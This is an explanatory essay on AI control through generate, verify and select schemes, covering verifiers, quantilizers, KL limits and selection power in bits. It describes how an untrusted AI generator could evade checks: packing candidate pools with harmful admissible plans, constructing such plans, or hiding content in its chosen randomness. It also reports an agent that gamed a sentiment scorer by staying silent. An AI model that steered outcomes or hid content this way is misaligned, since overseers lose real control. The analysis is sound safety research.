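# Random and threshold selection when an untrusted AI supplies the options

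## Generate, check and choose: the three steps

Some proposals for using a powerful AI system safely do not let it make the final decision. The AI suggests courses of action, a separate procedure checks each one against formal rules, and a simple mechanism such as a lottery picks one of those that passed. People then have to trust only the check and the selection mechanism. They do not need to understand how the AI works, and its developers need not have shown that its aims match theirs. Whether this works depends on how much the AI can still influence the outcome through the options it suggests.

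The *generator* is the system that proposes the options. It receives a description of the task, usually with the rules that a solution must obey, and produces a list of options, such as plans, designs, computer programs, or policies (rules that fix what a controller does in each situation). A generator is untrusted if nobody can rule out that its aims differ from its users' aims.

The *verifier* is the trusted procedure that checks each option against a specification, a formal statement of what a solution must and must not do. It passes or rejects each option and adds none of its own. The *selector* is the trusted rule that picks one of the options that passed, and people act on that option.

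An *admissible option* is any option that satisfies the specification, whether or not anyone has proposed it. The *candidate pool* contains only the options that the generator submitted to the verifier. Most of the difficulty comes from the difference between these two sets. In most practical problems there are far too many admissible options to list, while the pool may contain a few dozen. A *harmful admissible option* passes the check but does harm that the specification fails to exclude.

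### Why an untrusted searcher can be acceptable

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general framework for the checking step in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They start from the limits of testing, which can show that a system has a fault but can't rule out that an untested prompt would reveal one. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

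They want a quantitative guarantee instead, and their framework produces it from three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world outside it. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies evidence, at best a formal proof, that the system or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, gives an example of a specification that sets a fixed upper bound on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have stayed unhurt had the AI done nothing. Checking this requires a model of what the controller's commands do to people, because reading the commands is not enough.

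Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength on eleven levels, from no guarantee (level 0), through standard test suites and automated attacks, to a proof short enough for a person to read (level 10). They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 8, the user knows how much of the space of cases remains uncovered after a finite amount of checking. From level 9, the true probability of failure cannot exceed the verifier's figure.

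The framework places no condition on the AI itself, which may be uninterpretable and trained by unknown methods, provided that every output goes through the verifier before it reaches the world. The justification is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The authors argue that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that was enormously hard to discover, so humans need to understand only the checker.

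Dalrymple takes the same idea from certifying algorithms in computer science, which return, along with an answer, enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm it. Engineers can verify the simple program by hand, so a black-box AI can do the searching without weakening confidence in the proof. A hostile searcher can still waste time, withhold a proof or submit a false one, but a sound checker will reject any false proof.

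The asymmetry helps show whether the proof is right, but not whether the theorem is the one people needed. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define formally, so engineers will often use a proxy that is easier to measure. A proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary cases may stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable when the system it applies to is a strong planner.

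One of their examples shows how a gap can arise even in a well-defined domain. An AI translates a program from one programming language to another, and the specification requires that the two programs behave equivalently and that the new one contain no security flaw from a given list of classes. A translation with a flaw of an unlisted class would satisfy that specification if the two programs still behaved equivalently. They answer that nearly every approach to AI safety requires formalising its goals at some point, and that AI systems could help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree. The first point is fair as a comparison between approaches but does not narrow the gap, though the second might.

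### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

Before the framework paper, davidad (David Dalrymple's online name) had sketched the whole procedure, including the final choice, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. A March 2024 note on the post calls it largely outdated, but it is still useful here because it spells out a selector. Davidad's goal was an AI system that would help end the period of acute risk from advanced AI without creating catastrophic risks of its own.

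The work begins with AI services drafting a formal world model, which humans review. Other services help people express what they want in the model's language. Nobody tries to write down everything that humans value. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a walk-through that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie compare this to protecting someone's hearing, which a limit of 80 decibels can do without any theory of music. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows the approach's weakness, since a limit on loudness doesn't prevent other harms at a concert.

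The next step is to search for policies that do well under various weightings of the stakeholders' wishes, using reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward. A verified simulator supplies deliberately pessimistic scenarios, and a model checker tries to establish bounds on each policy's performance. AI heuristics speed up the model checker, but davidad restricts them so that they can change only its running time, not its verdict.

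A "bargaining solver" chooses among the policies. It calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other policy on offer would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. Where the choice involves chance, the solver takes its random numbers from a public source such as drand, which publishes random values that anyone can verify. Chance is only one part of the bargaining procedure, so the solver does not simply pick a policy at random. In the review that follows, stakeholders receive reports and decide collectively whether to deploy the result.

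The safeguards of public randomness, bargaining and review all operate after the pool of policies has formed. Public randomness lets an outsider confirm that nobody rigged the draw, but it doesn't affect which policies were in the pool. The bargaining solver compares only the policies that the search returned. The reports in the review compare the proposed policy with the status quo, not with admissible policies that nobody proposed.

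The post does contain two defences that act earlier. First, some of the AI services look for scenarios that satisfy every stated wish but that people would strongly disapprove of, so that harmful admissible options can be found before the generator uses them. How well this works depends on whether these services are as good at finding gaps as the generator is. Second, the checker uses a set of world models instead of one, and a policy must meet the specification under all of them at once. One commenter, who warned that a system able to find a suitable policy puts "adversarial pressure on your theorem", explained the hope that for any trick a hostile AI tries, some model in the set will expose it and the proof will fail. This helps against errors in the model, but a harm that the specification does not cover passes under every model in the set.

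The later Safeguarded AI programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research. Dalrymple's thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which AI systems help build the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. The thesis uses random numbers in the checking step, where the record of a randomised calculation can serve as the certificate if a full proof is out of reach. The checker confirms that the random numbers match a public beacon, so the AI cannot pick convenient ones.

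In November 2025 the programme dropped the strand that would have spent £18 million on specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills without a dedicated team. Dalrymple has since become technical advisor, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. As of November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page put the programme's total backing at £59 million and listed eight new projects, worth £22 million, on whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. The programme is due to finish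 at the end of 2027.

After these changes, AI still does the searching, and the checker stays small and trusted. Ammann says that as AI takes over more of the proof search, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans have to audit with care. The revised thesis also lists as an open question how far the approach depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable. It assumes that people need not trust these systems blindly, which is a weaker claim than saying that the systems' aims make no difference.

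### Random, quantilized and threshold selection

Several options may pass the verifier, so the selector needs a rule for choosing among them. The obvious rule is to take the option that scores highest on some measure of quality, such as cost or speed. Alternatives such as random and threshold selection deliberately optimize less.

Random selection draws one of the options that passed, with an equal chance for each. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted baseline, which is a distribution over options that people believe rarely produces harmful ones. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution and draws at random from it. With q at 1 per cent and a million equally likely options, it would draw from the top 10,000. Threshold selection accepts an option because its score reaches a fixed level, without looking for the best one. The gatekeeper uses a threshold rule for safety, since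 a system may go into use once its proven probability of harm falls below the agreed limit, even if a safer system is possible.

The argument for mild selection is that scores are imperfect. The top-scoring option among a million probably owes part of its rank to an error in the score, and a harder search for the top option picks up more of that error. A rule that settles for a good option, or picks at random from many good ones, is less likely to land on an extreme. Dalrymple and colleagues apply a related idea to their specifications, which may not contain unbounded measures of how good the world is. They want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise eases. For quantilizers, a theorem bounds the expected harm relative to the baseline.

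These arguments restrain the selector's own search. They do nothing to restrain a search that the generator carried out beforehand.

### A million plans, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose an electricity company needs a maintenance schedule for its power lines. The specification limits the crews' working hours, sets a deadline for each line and caps the number of lines out of service at once. Exactly 1,000,000 schedules satisfy it. In 100 of those, crews switch off both of one hospital's supply lines on the same night, a harm that nobody thought to exclude.

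If the company could draw uniformly from all the admissible plans, it would pick a harmful one with probability 100/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. But it cannot list a million plans, so it has a generator produce 50, checks them and draws one of the 50 uniformly. If k of the 50 are harmful, the chance of harm is k/50.

| How the pool comes about | Harmful plans in the pool | Chance that the draw picks one |
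|---|---|---|
| No pool: a uniform draw from all admissible plans | 100 of 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The generator samples 50 admissible plans uniformly | almost always none | 1 in 10,000 |
| The generator slips one harmful plan in among 49 harmless ones | 1 of 50 | 1 in 50 |
| The generator submits 50 of the 100 harmful plans | 50 of 50 | certain |

The second row shows that drawing from a small pool is exactly as safe for the company as drawing from the full million, provided the generator samples uniformly. About one such pool in 200 contains a harmful plan, and the draw then usually misses it, so the overall risk is still 1 in 10,000. Planting a single harmful plan in the pool makes the risk 200 times higher, and filling the pool with harmful plans makes it 10,000 times higher. A generator's selection power is how far it can raise an option's chance above that option's chance under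 the trusted baseline, and it is naturally measured in bits.

A generator needs some skill to produce the last row, because it has to tell the 100 harmful plans from the other 999,900, but it doesn't need malice. If the hospital's two lines run side by side, one crew can service both in a single trip, so a generator that searches only for the cheapest plans may fill the pool with harmful ones. An untrusted system that wanted to cut the hospital's power would submit the same pool on purpose.

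Inspecting the later steps would not reveal a fault in either case. All 50 plans satisfy the specification, so the verifier correctly passes them, and each has the same 2 per cent chance in the draw, which the company could run on public random numbers in front of witnesses. A quantilizer that ranked the 50 and drew from the best half would also pick a harmful plan, as would a rule that took the first plan to reach a fixed score. The selector determines which of the 50 plans the crews carry out, but the generator has already ensured that the hospital loses power whichever one is selected.

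## What a random draw guarantees, and when the guarantee fails

A random draw from a trusted baseline limits harm, and Jessica Taylor gave a short proof of how much for quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. She was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the harm but a great deal about the baseline, which an untrusted generator can corrupt. If the generator has packed the pool with harmful plans, drawing from it at random gives no protection.

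### Taylor's bound and its proof

D(a) is the probability that the trusted baseline produces option a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer keeps options that together hold a share q of the baseline's probability, and draws one of them in proportion to D. It never picks an option below the cut-off.

The theorem rests on one fact, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves as a lemma. The quantilizer never picks an option more than 1/q times as often as the baseline does:

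Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

The two sides are equal for options above the cut-off, because the quantilizer scales a share q of the baseline's probability up to 1. The left side is zero for options below it. The option at the cut-off needs a separate argument, because only part of its probability may fall within the share q. That option and the ones above it together hold at least q of the baseline's probability, so its own baseline probability D(a) is at least q minus the total for the options above it. Dividing by q shows that D(a)/q is at least the probability left for it in the draw.

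Now let c(a) be the harm that option a does, with c(a) zero or positive. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all options. Putting the larger quantity D(a)/q in place of each Q(a) cannot lower the sum, so

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the baseline.

The proof's only assumption about the harm is that it is never negative. Nobody has to know what the harm is, which options cause it, or whether it correlates with a high score, so the result appeals to people who expect their specifications to have gaps.

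In the electricity company's case, the baseline is a uniform draw from all admissible schedules, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. The bound grows as q shrinks.

| Fraction q | Schedules the quantilizer draws from | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 100% |

The figures in the last column are worst cases, but plausible ones. If the harmful schedules are also the cheapest, all 100 of them sit at the top of a ranking by cost. A selector that took the cheapest schedule would cut the hospital's power every time. With q at 1 per cent, the quantilizer would do so once in 100 draws on average.

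Among rules that respect a given limit on how much more often than the baseline they may pick any option, the quantilizer achieves the highest average score. A rule that exceeds the limit has a weaker guarantee, because all the harm might lie in the option whose probability it raises most. A rule that gives any chance to an option the baseline never produces has no guarantee, because the baseline's record provides no evidence of how bad that option could be.

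### Conditions on the harm, and on the number of draws

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the baseline to a big heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, even though no particular apple is known to be good. They also use the bound to choose q, by dividing the baseline's average harm by the risk people will accept. If the average harm is 0.0001 and a company accepts a risk of 0.1 per cent, it should set q at 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1. They worry that people could keep lowering q because performance seems to improve, while the risk rises unnoticed until a failure, possibly a sudden one.

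The guarantee also depends on harm never being negative. Carey considers options that can do unrecorded good as well as unrecorded harm, with the good limited to some amount g per option. The guarantee then weakens by up to g × (1 − q)/q. Suppose that 99 per cent of the baseline's options each do one unit of unrecorded good, while the remaining 1 per cent each do 99 units of unrecorded harm. The baseline's average net harm is zero, but a quantilizer with q at 0.01 might draw only from the bad 1 per cent and do 99 units of harm. If the unrecorded good and harm are both unlimited, Carey proves that only plain imitation of the baseline (q equal to 1) keeps any guarantee. It is therefore safer to judge whether a baseline deserves trust by its harms alone, without subtracting its benefits.

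Repetition also weakens the bound. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a harm requires three unusual decisions in a row and q is 0.01, each draw can make its step 100 times likelier, so three draws can make the whole sequence a million times likelier. If each decision risks a separate harm, the risks only add up, so twelve monthly schedules at 1 per cent each carry a total risk of at most 12 per cent.

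Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: a car that must climb out of a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In each, the visible score that the system received differed from the score that mattered. The systems learned from recordings of human play, and the quantilizers learned only from the recordings with the best visible scores. In all three tasks, the quantilizers beat a system that maximised the visible score. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one to which the theorem applied. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the baseline, and that a trained network only approximates the distribution in the theorem. The experiments are small, but the problem is general, since hardly anyone who wants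 to use the theorem will have an exact baseline to draw from.

### The generator in the baseline's place

Suppose the electricity company keeps the quantilizer but takes its schedules from the untrusted generator. Let G(a) be the probability that a random pick from the generator's submissions is option a. Every step of the proof works with G in place of D, and the result is

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the generator.

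The theorem still holds, but it is no longer useful because it compares the outcome with a pool that may be entirely harmful. If all 50 submitted schedules cut off the hospital, the right-hand side is at least 100 per cent, which places no limit on the probability of harm. If one of the 50 is harmful, the generator's rate is 2 per cent. A company that ranked the 50 by cost and drew from the cheapest 25 would then face a risk of up to 4 per cent, 400 times the risk under the uniform baseline.

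No value of q fixes this. With q at 1, the company makes a plain random draw, which has exactly the same rate of harm as the generator, and any smaller q loosens the bound further.

The protection returns only if something limits how far G departs from D. If the generator never submits an option more than t times as often as the baseline would, expected harm is at most t/q times the baseline's. The generator's selection power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of t. For example, the baseline gives each of the 100 harmful schedules a probability of 1/1,000,000, for a total risk of 1 in 10,000. A generator that submits only those schedules, each with probability 1/100, has a t of 10,000, which is just enough to make harm certain.

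### Where a trusted baseline could come from

Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their average error, but they leave both questions open. A uniform draw over admissible schedules is convenient in an example, where someone can stipulate that only 100 schedules in a million do harm. In practice nobody knows the count. A uniform draw may also be a poor baseline because people who write schedules follow many unwritten rules, and a schedule picked at random from everything the written rules allow would follow the unwritten ones only by chance.

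That is an argument for taking the baseline from people. MIRI's announcement suggests a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. In his July 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn proposed obtaining such a baseline by training a generative model on human writing, so that it learns to produce similar text. A user would then describe a task, state that a good person is attempting it, and let the model continue. The continuation is a sample from the distribution of things a good person might do.

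A single sample of this kind is about as capable, and about as dangerous, as a random well-meaning person. Jermyn thinks it is very unlikely to take over the world and just as unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the baseline. The sample may also be a person who mistakenly believes they are good, since such a person fits the description equally well. To get more out of the model, the user has to select harder, either by asking for an unusually able person or by taking many samples and keeping the best.

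Keeping the best of several samples and asking for a rare skill both reduce the same safety margin. Keeping the best of n samples makes any option at most n times likelier, because an option can win only if it appears in one of the n draws. Asking for a skill that one writer in a thousand has can multiply an option's probability by up to 1,000. Doing both with 100 samples can multiply it by up to 100,000, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance to one in ten.

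Jermyn worries about what selecting a one-in-a-million output might turn up. Under this much selection, a model may imitate a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and kindly biologist. Both score well and write much the same text until the difference matters. Jermyn concluded that quantilizers do little to make generative models more useful for safety, but suspected that the post had missed a better argument in Taylor's paper, about limiting impact only within a chosen domain. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that search without any human model, and that the bigger weakness is a training distribution that was never safe to begin with. The reply is fair, but it concedes that the guarantee is only as good as the underlying distribution, which is what matters when the generator is untrusted.

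Imitation without the extra selection has stronger defenders. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator. Their thesis covers only imitators themselves, so it does not address the worry about what hard selection would pick from an imitator's outputs.

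A model that predicted one planner perfectly would put nearly all its probability on the schedule that planner was going to write. The best 1 per cent would then be that same schedule, so the quantilizer would gain nothing. Designers could restore some variety by changing the circumstances, such as the order in which the planner sees the options, and drawing from the resulting decisions. They would also have to decide which changes are harmless.

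### Staying close to a learned imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an optimiser works on top of an imitator. It examines a common precaution in training language models. Developers use reinforcement learning to raise a model's reward, but penalise it for drifting from a base model that only predicts human text. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence an observer of the system's actions would gain that the system, and not the base model, had produced them.

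A quantilizer is a special case of staying close in this sense. It never multiplies a probability by more than 1/q, so its KL divergence from the baseline is at most the natural logarithm of 1/q, or 4.6 nats when q is 0.01. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of roughly 22,000.

Problems arise because an agent can be close to the model without being close to the people the model imitates. Suppose that the company's engineers never switch off both of the hospital's lines, and that a model trained on their schedules gives this mistake a chance of one in a thousand. The model is excellent by the usual training measure, since the divergence from the engineers' behaviour to its own is about 0.001. An agent that makes the mistake exactly as often as the model has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the engineers is infinite because it sometimes does what they never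 do. Training reduces the model's divergence from the engineers, while safety depends on the agent's divergence from them.

Their main theorem makes the gap much wider. It concerns an ideal predictor that weights every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. For any hypothesis that fits the humans' record, there is a slightly longer one under which the humans behave the same way until some event E that has never yet happened, and from then on do whatever earns nearly the highest reward. The extra length describes E, the reward and a search procedure. Both hypotheses predict all past data equally well, so the longer one always keeps some weight. When E occurs, an agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour, which adds a one-off KL divergence of about the length of that description.

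More training data barely helps, because it only rules out some of the events that could serve as E. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that no dataset contained.

Their experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model that was near the state of the art at the time, as both the base model and the student. An agent played the teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were, according to an automatic sentiment scorer. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). It learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The scorer rated each empty reply as neutral, which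 earned half the maximum score. The agent used much of its budget to establish the silence in the first few turns, and continuing it used almost none.

GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching better than that of the agent with the 20-nat budget in 89 per cent of transcript comparisons. Lengthening the conversations without raising the budget did not make the silences rarer, so a small divergence per word is not reassuring if the total is large. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like the agent's, which suggests that the agent had moved further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them.

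The theory describes a predictor that nobody can build, and the paper acknowledges that current systems are too weak to show the failure in full. The silent teacher result confirms that a simple pattern can be reached with only a small departure from an imitator, but not that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also needs. The paper's reply on realism is that the ideal predictor stands for extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a flaw in it should worry people as real systems come closer to it. A predictor in a new situation should not rule out what it doesn't know enough to exclude.

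How much this matters for random draws depends on how many are made in sequence. If an imitator gives a harmful pattern a chance of one in a trillion, a single draw with q at 0.01 multiplies that chance by at most 100, to one in ten billion, which is still negligible. Twelve such draws in a row can multiply the chance of a particular sequence by up to 10 to the power 24, which could make a harmful pattern that unfolds over a year a realistic possibility. So mild selection from an imitator looks defensible for isolated decisions and much less so for long-running control.

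Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator. It keeps every plausible hypothesis about the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. If the true hypothesis is among those kept, which holds with high probability given suitable settings, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the humans do. So if a selector makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does, the same limit holds relative to the humans, and Taylor's bound is again based on behavior people have reason to trust. Consensus sampling applies a related kind of caution across several models.

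The drawback is that the system sometimes asks for help instead of acting, although it provably does so less often over time. There is also no practical way yet to compute such an imitator. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the plausible hypotheses.

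### What the verifier leaves open

The origin of the pool matters much less if the specification is complete, meaning that no admissible option causes any of the harms people want to exclude. The verifier will then reject any harmful option the generator submits.

The generator can still steer the outcome. All 50 schedules might repair the eastern suburbs first, or depend on the same contractor, and the random draw would then decide only the details. The generator can also hold up the work by submitting nothing. For one maintenance season this is a nuisance. If the same system supplies the options for every decision over many years, its preferences settle a great deal that people thought they had left to chance. Anyone who considers this drift a harm in itself has to write it into the specification, which shows how much a "complete" specification must cover.

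When the specification is incomplete, an obvious remedy is to inspect the chosen option again before acting on it. This would probably work for the hospital, because anyone with a map of the network can see that both lines are off on the same night, and the company's only mistake was not checking. Other harms are not visible in this way, and inspection cannot detect some of them even in principle.

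In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about output filters, programs that read a model's answer and decide whether to block it. For every language model M whose outputs are varied enough, there is another model M′ with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of M, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Such a filter can block the harmful outputs only by blocking harmless ones too.

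The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a long time to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe that such puzzles exist, though nobody has proved it. The formal version of the theorem uses a well-known one based on repeatedly squaring a number. The theorem also assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard of harm while in use. Ball and colleagues think of this standard as nature's verdict, which arrives when someone carries out the plan. The theorem still holds if the filter saw examples of harmful and harmless outputs during its training.

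The proof shows that bad cases exist but gives little indication of how common they are. It defines harm to match the hidden content in the outputs of M′, which makes the case contrived. Ball and colleagues note that filtering is trivial wherever harm is easy to judge, so the theorem doesn't rule out using the hospital's map-reader. They answer the objection that the case is artificial with examples from cryptography, where weaknesses that seemed purely theoretical later allowed real thefts. Their conclusion that safety cannot come from filters outside the model goes further than the theorem, because a filter that fails against some possible model may still stop most of the harm from the models people actually use.

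The theorem bears directly on proposals to have a stronger AI check the actions a weaker one suggests. Ball and colleagues apply it to Bengio and colleagues' plan for a "Scientist AI", in which one such system would propose experiments and a more powerful one would assess their safety. They show that the more powerful system may still miss dangerous proposals. The theorem also shows a limit of the principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A harmful plan, unlike a proof, need not contain evidence that would let a checker detect its harm in time.

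M′ draws its outputs from the same distribution as M, but it chooses the random numbers itself and hides the harmful content in that choice. If users ran a trusted M on random numbers from a public source, and could confirm that the output followed from them, M′ could not hide content this way. Inspecting the finished output cannot replace this control over how it is produced.

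## Measuring the generator's selection power in bits

A generator's control over the outcome comes down to how far it can raise an option above the chance that the trusted baseline gives it. D(a) is again the probability that the baseline produces option a. Let P(a) be the probability that people end up acting on option a, after the generator has proposed, the verifier has checked and the selector has picked. The generator's selection power is the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio between the two:

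selection power = log₂ of the largest P(a) / D(a), over all options a

With one bit, the generator can double an option's chance of being chosen. With ten bits it can multiply the chance by 1,024, and with zero bits it cannot raise any option's chance. If the generator can get an option chosen that the baseline never produces, the ratio of the two chances is infinite and the baseline's record offers no protection.

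A generator with k bits satisfies P(a) ≤ 2^k × D(a) for every option. Adding this up over all the harmful options gives

chance of harm ≤ 2^k × baseline chance of harm.

The sum works for any set of options, so nobody has to know which ones are harmful. A company that trusts its baseline and knows k can calculate its worst case.

The probability ratios from successive steps multiply, so their bits add. Suppose the generator has k bits of selection power over the options that reach the selector, and the selector is a quantilizer that keeps the best fraction q. By the lemma behind Taylor's theorem, the quantilizer picks any option at most 1/q times as often as a random draw from the submissions would. The total is therefore at most k + log₂(1/q) bits. Keeping the best half adds at most one bit, and keeping the best 1 per cent adds at most about 6.6.

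The KL divergence, which Cohen and colleagues used to limit the teaching agent in their experiment, averages the logarithm of the same kind of ratio over the agent's own choices. Selection power uses the worst case instead of the average, which matters when the harm is rare. Suppose a system copies the baseline on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day does something that the baseline would do once in a billion days. Its divergence from the baseline is only about 0.02 bits a day, but its selection power is 20 bits, because it makes that act a million times more likely.

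### The pool of fifty schedules

Each of the electricity company's million admissible schedules has a baseline chance of one in a million of being selected. If the generator chooses the 50 schedules in the pool, each of them has a 1 in 50 chance in the draw, which is 20,000 times the baseline, or 14.3 bits. Multiplying the baseline risk of harm, 1 in 10,000, by 20,000 gives 2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound does not rule out certain harm, and harm is certain if all 50 schedules in the pool are harmful.

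If the baseline is uniform over M options and the selector draws uniformly at random from m distinct submissions, the ratio is M/m, so requiring a larger pool reduces the generator's selection power.

| Distinct schedules the generator must submit | Largest ratio | Selection power | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 100% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 14.3 bits | 100% |
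| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 10% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 4.3 bits | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.01% |

With a quota of 50,000, the generator can still include all 100 harmful schedules, but it must also include 49,900 harmless ones. This protects the company even if it doesn't know that the harm exists. However, the company must check 50,000 schedules instead of 50, and it can easily lose the protection by filtering them afterwards. If it ranks the 50,000 by cost and draws from the cheapest 1 per cent, the 500 schedules left may include all 100 harmful ones, which would raise the risk to 20 per cent.

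Nobody can determine the generator's selection power from the finished pool alone. A generator that samples 50 schedules uniformly uses zero bits, because P(a) includes the randomness of its sampling, and before sampling every schedule has the same one-in-a-million chance of being the final choice. A generator that picked those same 50 on purpose would use 14.3 bits. The two pools are identical, so the company should assume the generator used as much selection power as the company's rules allow.

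### A generator that can only search

The generator has less power if it can only draw N schedules at random from the baseline and submit the m that suit it best, rather than write whatever schedules it wants. The selector then picks one of the m uniformly at random.

On average, option a turns up N × D(a) times among the N draws. Even if the generator submits every copy, each place in the pool has only a 1/m chance in the final draw. So

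P(a) ≤ (N/m) × D(a),

and the chance of harm is at most N/m times the baseline risk. The selection power is at most log₂(N/m) bits.

With N = 10,000 and m = 50, the factor is 200 (7.6 bits) and the risk is at most 2 per cent. The bound is almost exact here because about one of the 10,000 draws is harmful on average, and a hostile generator submits it along with 49 harmless schedules. With 500,000 draws it would find about 50 harmful ones, enough to fill the pool. A generator that must submit every draw has no selection power, however many draws it makes.

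When the generator submits a single option (m = 1), an exact formula is available. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, consider a supplier choosing from N independent candidates, each with a probability ε of a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one candidate has the flaw is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is close to Nε when Nε is small. With 10,000 draws and the company's baseline risk, the formula gives 63 per cent, compared with 100 per cent from the simple bound.

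### A generator that can construct

A capable planner can build a harmful schedule directly. It can start with the night on which both of the hospital's lines are off, then arrange the other jobs around it until the schedule meets every rule. This takes little work and replaces hundreds of thousands of random draws.

The proof of the N/m bound doesn't cover constructed schedules, because they are not draws from the baseline. The number of schedules the generator has considered then reflects its work rather than its selection power, and the limit on that power returns to the 14.3 bits that a pool of 50 allows. Limiting the generator's computing time may not help either, since the time needed for 10,000 random draws may also be enough to construct 50 well-aimed schedules.

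To limit a generator to some N, the company needs to stop it from working backwards from the outcome to the proposal. A cryptographic hash function prevents this kind of reversal by scrambling its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output except by trial and error.

### Quantilizers and short messages

A quantilizer with q at 1 per cent has 6.6 bits of selection power of its own. According to one argument, it is roughly equivalent to an optimizer that always takes the best option it can express in 6.6 bits of output.

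The optimizer can match the quantilizer even if it can communicate only by naming a position on a long list of baseline draws generated by a public random source. About one draw in 100 belongs to the best 1 per cent, so the optimizer should find one within the first few hundred positions. A position up to 100 takes 6.6 bits to write down.

The converse assumes that the baseline favours plans with short descriptions. An optimizer with n bits of output can express at most 2^n plans, and the baseline must give each of them a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), where c is a fixed number of extra bits. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) then does at least as well as the optimizer. The optimizer's best plan has a baseline probability of at least q, so every plan the quantilizer keeps scores at least as high.

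The electricity company example supports the claim that a short message can match a quantilizer. A list of 100 random schedules has a 63 per cent chance of containing one from the best 1 per cent, and a list of 500 has a chance of over 99 per cent. The optimizer therefore needs about two extra bits to match the quantilizer reliably. Each extra bit doubles the worst-case risk, so this constant matters here, though computer scientists would usually ignore one so small. The chance that the list contains a harmful schedule is 1 per cent with 100 schedules, the same as the quantilizer's worst case, and nearly 5 per cent with 500.

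These figures hold even if the optimizer is hostile. An optimizer trying to cut off the hospital can at most pick a harmful schedule that happens to be on the list. So the company could let an untrusted system make the final choice, without a lottery afterwards, as long as a trusted process writes a fresh list each time.

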